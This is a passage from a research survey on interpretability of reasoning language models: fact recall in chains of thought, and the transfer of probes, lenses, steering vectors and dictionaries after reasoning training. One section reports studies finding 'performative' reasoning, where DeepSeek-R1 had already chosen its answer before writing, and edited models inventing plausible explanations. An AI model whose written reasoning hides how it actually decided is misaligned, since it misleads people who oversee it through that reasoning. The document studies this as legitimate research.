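Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because an accuracy measured from ten chains has a standard error of up to 16 points, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. The average difference per question would be a better measure. False facts might also reflect weak knowledge about a subject rather than cause the wrong answer. They can still be a useful warning sign. In a simulation, choosing only chains whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

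### Stored facts that a direct question misses

If thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, it should do little for facts the model never stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably learned it. For example, the model has to continue a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money that stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In a second task, it reads the same passage followed by a question about the bassist. The model attempts each task eight times with thinking off, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right.

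The test for counting a fact as "known" is stricter. Without the passage, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two ask for the bassist, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of all facts. The share recovered is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Encoded, known directly | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Share of direct misses that thinking recovered |
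|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted to reason) | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B (prompted to reason) | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that direct questions missed. For facts that were not encoded, Calderon and colleagues report a recovery rate of 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another. Their counts for GPT-5-mini give 19%, which fits the wider range. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular pages.

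The large difference between encoded and non-encoded facts suggests that thinking retrieves stored facts. It is weaker evidence against inference, because a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The strict test for "known" could also exaggerate the recovery. A model that was right in four of eight attempts at one question needs only one more correct answer for the fact to pass. Repeating the test with thinking off would show how many facts pass the second time by chance.

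GPT-4.1 and the Gemma3 models were not specifically trained to think, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. This made the larger Gemma3 models more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less consistent in doing so. In most of the models trained to think, thinking improved both the chance of at least one correct answer and consistency. Reasoning training may therefore be necessary for much of the benefit, although the researchers caution that the model families differ in other ways.

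### Rewarding recall through reasoning

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared open reasoning models with and without reasoning, inserting an empty thinking block to prevent it. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 41.4% to 55.1%. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. This may be because a small model stores too few facts for its written reasoning to retrieve, rather than because the model was distilled.

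Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA by another 1.1 points, but it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt infer that existing reasoning training, which concentrates on subjects such as mathematics, leaves room to improve recall. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers after a chain of thought.

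| Test | Before | After fine-tuning on its own correct chains | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain from reinforcement learning was statistically significant on every test except SimpleQA. Fine-tuning produced smaller gains. It used reasoning chains that the model had written before training began, so this result fits the earlier finding that it matters whether the model makes new attempts during training.

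It is unclear whether this training improved recall through the written text or within a single forward pass. On TriviaQA, the average chain grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often stated the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model first suggested Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling", which looks like better recall before any text is written. In another example, the original model immediately placed a Mexican dam in South Africa, whereas the trained model first named Mexico, then Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, before returning to Mexico.

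Testing the trained model with an empty thinking block would help separate better recall within the layers from recall that depends on the written text. If its score without reasoning rose as much as its score with reasoning, the improvement would not depend on the written text. *Beyond Reasoning* has shown that reinforcement learning can improve direct answers, so both effects are plausible.

### Reading the answer by layer and by token

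In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one probe per layer to predict which option a model would eventually choose on multiple-choice questions, using its internal states at different points in the unfinished chain of thought. They used attention probes, which combine the states at all tokens so far and give more weight to the informative ones, whereas an ordinary probe uses the state at a single token.

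In DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the model's eventual choice correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the chain, compared with 32% for a single-token probe and 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The choice is therefore not readable at every token, and a study that probes one arbitrary token could easily miss it.

The table compares three models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

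| Model | Layers where probes could read the choice | Point in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | About 20 to 60, of 61 | Well above chance before reasoning starts |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Roughly the upper two thirds | Also before reasoning starts |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The upper half | Near chance at first, with a sharp rise in the second half |

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But the probe assigned a probability above 90% to the model's eventual choice before the chain of thought began, and this probability barely changed as the model wrote. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the probes' accuracy rose gradually, which suggests that the models chose their answers while writing.

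These results fit the experiments with thinking switched off. GPT-OSS-20B scored three quarters as high on TriviaQA without reasoning as with it, and GPT-5 could recall about three quarters of its encoded and known facts without thinking. The model can retrieve facts like these before it writes anything, so thinking doesn't need to move their recall into the written text.

Comparing the large models with the 1.5B model reveals little about the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek-R1 has about 450 times as many weights as the 1.5B model and the study did not test the model that the 1.5B version started from. Probe accuracy in the distilled models increased with size, from 55% at 1.5B to 64% at 7B, 72% at 14B and 73% at 32B. This may be because larger models already know more answers at the start. In the 14B and 32B models, the probes failed at most layers, perhaps because their training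 was unstable, so the results do not reliably show how accuracy varies with depth in those two models.

As in other multiple-choice tests, the probes also detect only the choice of a letter, not the fact behind it. Late in a chain of thought, a probe may pick up an option that the model has already written. This is a particular concern for the 1.5B model, because in the smaller models the probes had less of an advantage over another language model given only the text.

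### Looking for a linking entity

Questions that combine two facts let researchers look for an intermediate step. To name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, a model can first recall the linking entity, Justin Bieber, and then his mother, Pattie Mallette. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, checked whether the linking entity could be read from the model's internal states as well as its written reasoning.

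They trained probes on single-fact questions, such as the name of Hailey Bieber's spouse, to predict the answer's first token from the state at the subject's last token. They chose one layer near the middle of each model (layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 18 in Qwen3-8B and 22 in Gemma-2-9B). They then applied the probe to the two-fact questions at two places, the subject's last token in the question and the same token in the first step of the written reasoning.

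This design could show whether the entity becomes readable only once the model starts writing. But Hong and colleagues counted the entity as present if the probe found it at either place, and they don't report the two places separately. They also tested chat models that wrote short reasoning, with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode off, so the study offers a useful method but no evidence about long chains of thought.

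In 32% of cases for Llama, 43% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma, the text contained a linking entity that the probe found at neither place. This doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that the model reached its answer by a shortcut, without recalling the entity internally. In "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber", the model chooses "Justin" at the word "is", so the last layer must have given the name some probability there. The probe read only one middle layer, at the token before "is". A miss means the entity wasn't readable at that layer and token, but the model may still have recalled it one token later.

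A tuned lens applied to every layer at the same two places agreed with the probe in 86% to 92% of cases, mostly because neither found the entity. It couldn't detect recall at "is" either. In a patching test, the researchers replaced the state for the linking entity with one from an unrelated question. Before they trained the models to report their reasoning more accurately, this changed the output in about 61% of the cases they examined, compared with about 65% afterwards. The state evidently matters, but the test counted any change in the output, so it doesn't show that the model switched to the answer that fits the new entity.

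The measured effect of reasoning training on recall can depend on which token researchers examine. Suppose a lens applied at the end of a question finds "Kipling" at layer 25 in a chat model but at no layer in the reasoning model derived from it. The reasoning model might still retrieve the name at layer 25, but 40 tokens later, after writing about India. Researchers who looked only at the end of the question could then conclude that training had damaged recall, when it had only moved recall to a later token. Looking just before the final answer can lead to the opposite mistake, because copying "Kipling" from the chain of thought could look like faster recall.

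The token just before the right name first appears in the text is a better place to look. But a model that lists several candidates may write the right name before it ranks that name above the others, so researchers would also need to track the competing names through the rest of the chain.

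## Do probes, lenses and other tools still work after reasoning training?

Researchers need a probe or a lens to look for a fact inside a chain of thought, and they fit most of these tools to a single checkpoint. Reusing the tools on a reasoning model would save the work of fitting new ones. It would also show what the training changed, because a tool that stops working points to a difference between the original checkpoint and the reasoning model.

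In the published tests, probes transfer well from base models to distilled ones, while steering directions transfer with mixed results. Only the knowledge-editing experiments involve facts stored in the weights, and in those the edited model often reverts to the old fact once it starts to reason.

### A probe for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the closest thing to a transfer test for a truth probe, although its probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models, using 450 prompts that included pairs with the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to DeepSeek's distilled model and to the developer's chat model.

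Each of the four distilled models forms a matched pair with one of these base models. The 70B distilled model, which is not in the study, would be a harder case because it started from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A probe from the base model would have to keep working after chat training as well as reasoning training.

| Base model | AUROC of base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
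|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

After distillation, the AUROC fell by at most 0.011, and on a second set of prompts from other sources it changed by −0.015 to +0.042. Yet the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 30° to 35°.

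A rotation of that size costs less than one might expect. Suppose that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages $d'$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the states form two round clouds, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For the 14B model, the distilled model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.923, which corresponds to $d' = 2.02$. A rotation of 31.2° leaves 86% of that, or 1.72, and an AUROC of 0.889. The base probe did slightly better than this, at 0.903. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe ignores.

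Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the harmfulness direction. A truth direction would therefore probably rotate too, although none of the 38 labels concerned truth.

The probes' threshold transferred less well to the distilled models than their ranking of prompts did. At the original threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Since the AUROC on these prompts barely changed, the scores apparently rose overall. The probes also respond partly to wording. On the second set of prompts, a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base-model probes.

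In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested four checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. The probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the internal states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so the run barely tested whether the probe still works when those states change. One of these checkpoints was the Llama model that Nepal and colleagues used in their layer-removal experiments, which makes it less surprising that they found the same layers important before and after its training.

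### Probes for reasoning steps

In mathematics, probes trained on one version of a model also work on other versions. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had the base, chat and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps. It took the state just before each step marker and trained one probe per step to distinguish that step's state from the others. Averaged over all layers, base probes were 82% to 99% accurate on the distilled model, and chat probes were 77% to nearly 100% accurate. At the best layer, most transfers exceeded 90% accuracy.

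Some of these figures are weaker than they look. The distilled model wrote 6.9 steps per problem on average, so at most about one in seven of its states comes just before step 4. If the test included all the steps, a classifier that always answered "not step 4" would be right about 85% of the time, whereas the chat model's probe for that step was right 77% of the time. Reporting AUROC would have avoided this problem.

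Sun and colleagues also fitted new probes to each model and found that they could detect the approaching final answer at earlier layers in the distilled model. At the first layer tested, accuracy was above 99% in the distilled model, 93% in the base model and 80% in the chat model. They conclude that distillation moves this signal to shallower layers. But the state at a layer that shallow mostly reflects the current token, so the result may only mean that the distilled model writes more distinctive punctuation before its answer.

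*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, by Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), transfers a probe between two models with different reasoning training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40 (40 × 14 / 20). A probe could detect whether the model had found a solution. They then used a method called Emb2Emb to convert the probe's direction for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose states have more dimensions.

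In both models, Lee and colleagues used the converted direction to find MLP weights that promote words for success and failure. But the mechanism was spread over many more attention heads in the larger model. Disabling three heads stopped the small model from recognizing its correct solutions. In the larger one, the researchers had to disable 351 of 1,920 heads, and the model usually rejected the right solution at first, then corrected itself. The target number was in the prompt, so neither model had to recall anything to check its work.

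### Steering directions

A steering direction can transfer even when the base model does not use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, often after writing "Wait", in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). They fed traces written by DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B to both that model and its base model. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 states from about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking event and subtracted the average state over the traces.

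Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as with the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents some more abstract concept in this direction, and that distillation trained the network to backtrack in response.

The direction worked poorly as a probe for backtracking, even in the model it steered. It was present in many passages without backtracking and absent from some that had it. Adding random noise also made "wait" appear more often, though the increase was smaller than with the direction.

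The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of 42°, but this figure is hard to compare with the rotations above. Tsatsos found that a few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity unless one rescales them. Without rescaling, the similarity for a single pair of models varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, left a model's weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one steering vector for each layer. They then swapped the vectors among base, chat and mathematics models of the same size. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, scored on MATH-500.

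| Vectors added to the base model | MATH-500 score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | ±11.8 |
| Its own | 74.1 | ±0.6 |
| The chat model's | 48.0 | ±11.5 |
| The mathematics model's | 66.3 | ±2.4 |

The chat model's vectors gave (48.0 − 30.0)/(74.1 − 30.0) = 41% of the gain from the base model's own vectors, but this figure is very uncertain because the spreads were nearly 12 points. Over six benchmarks, it was 36%. One transfer gave −34%, but the drop was small. The mathematics model's vectors lowered the chat model's average by one point, and the chat model's own vectors had raised it by only three.

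In all three model families, base vectors helped the chat model more than chat vectors helped the base model. Du and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they copied states between base and chat models. With Llama, however, base vectors gave the chat model 74% of the gain from its own vectors with one prompt template and no gain with another.

These vectors can also raise scores largely by changing how the answer begins. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the gain. A vector that works in two models may therefore just trigger the same useful opening in both.

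*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models at selected tokens to try to make them behave like their reasoning versions. At 32B, this closed more of the gap between base and reasoning model when the target was Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, than when it was DeepSeek's distilled model or QwQ-32B. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, only about 5% to 12% of the tokens were steered. The study concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. That would make tools fitted to a base model safer to reuse after reinforcement learning than after distillation.

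### Lenses

The logit lens requires no training, so a researcher can run it on any checkpoint. But post-training may change the output matrix as well as the internal states, and the lens will produce a reading with either the base model's matrix or the post-trained model's. Ward and colleagues used both matrices to read their backtracking directions. The base model's layer-10 direction did not promote "wait" or "but", so its effect must come from later layers.

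Tsatsos applied the lens to the harmfulness direction. In the two larger Qwen pairs, the top tokens included words such as "anonymous" both before and after distillation, while in the other two pairs the top tokens were unreadable fragments. Neither experiment tracked the answer to a factual question.

The tuned lens result for LLaMA and Vicuna gives a rough idea of the error from reusing a base model's lens after chat training. Comparing the base model's lens with a newly fitted one at each layer of a reasoning checkpoint would measure the error after reasoning training.

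### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal state by combining a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and researchers then try to interpret those features. Tsatsos cites two tests of whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on the chat model. In Mistral-7B, Kissane and colleagues found that the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. In the first Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's states poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse in three other model families, and that the base dictionary's features activated in different patterns.

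Researchers who study reasoning models often train a new dictionary instead. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), for example, trained one on a large collection of R1's traces. This avoids transfer errors, but feature 512 in one dictionary is then unrelated to feature 512 in another.

A crosscoder solves that problem by learning a single dictionary for two models. Each feature has one activation but two output vectors, $d_A$ for the base model and $d_B$ for the distilled model. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) measured how far a feature belongs to the distilled model by

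$$\text{share} = \frac{\|d_B\|}{\|d_A\| + \|d_B\|}.$$

Researchers trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of three Qwen models, from 1.5B to 14B parameters, and DeepSeek's distilled versions of them. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from reasoning traces and half from general text. A feature score of 0.5 means that the Qwen model and its distilled version share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that only the distilled version has it. Most features scored close to 0.5. The features specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction and for checking a calculation.

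When Baek and Tegmark removed features associated with words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", the scores of those words dropped sharply in the distilled models but barely changed in the base models. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the features. They removed only features with a share above 0.5, whose vectors are longer in the distilled model, so removing them took more out of that model.

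The paper does not look at factual features, but a crosscoder could show whether a feature for, say, capital cities has the same strength in both models. Checking whether such a feature had moved to a different depth would require one crosscoder per layer.

### Edited facts

Knowledge editing rewrites a fact in a model's weights, and researchers usually test it by prompting the model directly for the new answer. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that an edited reasoning model can produce the right next token and then often return to the outdated fact in its chain of thought. It may also invent a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning consistent. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same finding, partly in the same words, so the two papers hardly count as independent evidence.

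Long reasoning gives an edited model more chances to recall the old fact. Suppose an edit makes the model name Melbourne as the capital of Australia. In its chain of thought, the model may still recall that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, a related fact that the edit did not change. If each chain contained 20 such recollections, each with an independent 5% chance of bringing back the old answer, the old answer would appear in 64% of chains ($1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$). Attention could then copy it into the final answer.

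*CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that also process images, argues that these failures went unnoticed because standard tests never inspect the chain of thought. It uses another language model to read the whole chain and judge whether the reasoning uses the new fact. Its editing method leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves each edit when needed.

Some edits still work when a model reasons step by step. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts into a conditional memory, a set of embeddings that the text can activate. After edits from 3,000 test cases, the model could use the new facts in questions that link as many as four of them. Writing out the intermediate steps may help, because each step can activate the edited memory again. However, this result comes from prompting a model to reason, not from testing one that has had reasoning training.

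All of these tests apply an editing method to a finished model, so they don't show whether an edit made to a base model would survive reasoning training. To test that, researchers would have to edit the base model and then train it.

### Repairing a transfer with a learned map

If training moves a fact's representation to a new direction, a researcher may be able to translate between the two models instead of refitting the probe. The usual method runs both models on the same text and fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $c$ so that

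$$x_A \approx M x_B + c,$$

where $x_A$ is the old model's state and $x_B$ the new model's. If the old probe computes $w \cdot x_A + b$, its translated score on the new model is

$$w \cdot (Mx_B + c) + b = (M^{\top}w)\cdot x_B + (w \cdot c + b).$$

The map thus corrects both the probe's direction and its threshold, and it can be fitted without truth labels. Suppose the base model represents a true statement as (1, 0) and a false one as (−1, 0), while the reasoning model uses (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe from the base model with $w = (1, 0)$ gives both statements a score of zero in the reasoning model. A map that rotates the states back by 90° turns the probe into (0, 1), which separates them.

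*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used such maps between models of different sizes from the same family. Across eight classification tasks, a probe transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as the larger model's own probe. Steering vectors that change the language of a response worked for some languages when transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, but barely worked for others. Transferred dictionaries were clearly worse than newly trained ones, though they were a good starting point for further training.

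Two checkpoints of one model have states of the same size, so mapping between them should be easier than in these experiments. The unchanged probe is also a baseline, and any improvement over it measures how much performance the map restores.

But a map fitted to minimize the average squared error will favour directions along which the states vary a lot, so it may lose a faint truth signal. A map fitted to encyclopedia text may also fail inside a chain of thought. If the signal has moved to a later layer, a map between states at the old layer can't recover it, and the researcher would have to pair different layers. Even a perfect repair only shows that the information can be decoded.

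### When a tool stays accurate but loses its meaning

A probe can stay accurate even after the model starts using the information differently. The backtracking direction is an example of such a change. If an uncertainty probe trained on the base model still worked in a distilled model, its score could now also predict that the model is about to backtrack. Someone who read the score as uncertainty about a fact might instead be seeing a tendency to double-check.

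Models that give the same answers can base them on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage. For the median pair, one model's log-odds for "yes" explained 72% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers deleted individual sentences, the effects on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other.

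Internal measurements could be even more misleading. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models but explained less than 1% of the variation in the effects of deleting a sentence. Two models agree on answers partly because both know the right one, and the gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues accounted for this. They included no reasoning checkpoints, but their method would work for testing a truth probe. If deleting a sentence from the chain of thought changes the model's answer but not the probe's score, or the reverse, the probe is tracking something other than the model's answer.

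The states inside a chain of thought may also differ from anything in a truth probe's training data, which usually consists of short, plain statements. A reasoning trace may include "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as a guess that the model later rejects. It is unclear whether a probe would respond to the falsehood, the model's uncertainty or the stage of the reasoning.

The best place to probe a model can change with the sampling temperature. Xi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether answers to trivia questions were correct, and chose the best probe for each model on traces sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.5, which makes the model's word choices more random, the best probe for Ministral moved from the MLP output at layer 20 to the residual stream at layer 24, while Qwen's stayed in the same place. Such a move can be chance if several layers score almost equally. But because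 temperature may also shift the best layer, a similar shift between two checkpoints is not enough to show an effect of training.

The layout of the text can affect a probe more than distillation does. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the chat model's states to predict whether the model's final answer to a GSM8K problem would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.87 on GSM8K problems with numbered steps, 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on MMLU. On GSM8K problems that the model solved in its own format, the AUROC was 0.60, even though the weights and the type of problem were the same. This was a far larger drop in performance than distillation had caused in the harmfulness probes.

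### Testing a truth probe on a new checkpoint

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe at layer 14 of a 32-layer base model and wants to use it on the reasoning model trained from that base. The numbers here are invented. In the base model, true statements score 1.25 on average and false ones score −1.25, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the probe is right 89% of the time, and its AUROC is 0.96.

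1. **Score the old probe.** Run the same plain statements through the reasoning model and record both the accuracy at the old threshold and the AUROC.
2. **Refit it.** Train a new probe on the reasoning model at the same layer, with the same labelled statements, and test both probes on topics that neither has seen. A classifier that sees only the text should run alongside them.
3. **Repeat at every layer.** Do this in both models, since a probe that works best at layer 20 in both has not moved.

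The table shows three ways in which the transfer could go wrong.

| Invented case | Old probe, layer 14: accuracy | Old probe, layer 14: AUROC | Refitted probe, layer 14: AUROC | Refitted probe, layer 20: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 89% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Moved threshold | 70% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Rotated direction | 63% | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shifted layer | 63% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

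In the moved-threshold case, every score rises by 1.5, so false statements now average 0.25 and more than half of them are classified as true. The statements keep the same ranking, so raising the threshold from 0 to 1.5 restores the 89% accuracy.

When the direction that encodes the information has rotated by 75°, the old probe keeps only 26% of the separation. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but a refitted probe or a learned map can. The old probe does equally badly when the information has shifted to a later layer, and refitting it at layer 14 doesn't help because the information isn't readable there yet. Training could cause several of these changes at once, so it is worth testing the base model's probes from every layer on every layer of the reasoning model.

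4. **Go inside the trace.** Collect true and false claims from the reasoning model's chains of thought, and have both models read the same chains. Suppose the old probe's AUROC on these claims is 0.73 in the reasoning model. If it is 0.74 in the base model, the unfamiliar text is the likely cause. If it is 0.93 in the base model, the training is.

5. **Intervene.** Add the probe's direction to the state of a false statement and measure the change in the log-odds of "TRUE" over "FALSE", with a random direction of the same length as a control. Suppose the old direction adds 3.0 in the base model but only 0.2 in the reasoning model, and the random one adds 0.1 in both. If the refitted direction adds 2.8 in the reasoning model, that model still uses the information, but in its new direction. If the refitted direction also adds only 0.2, the probe can decode the truth at that layer without having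 found anything that the answer depends on.

Researchers should also run the intervention in the middle of a chain of thought, where the model still has time to correct itself before it answers. A truth probe classifies statements that already contain the answer, so studying recall would require repeating the whole procedure with a probe that predicts the missing name.
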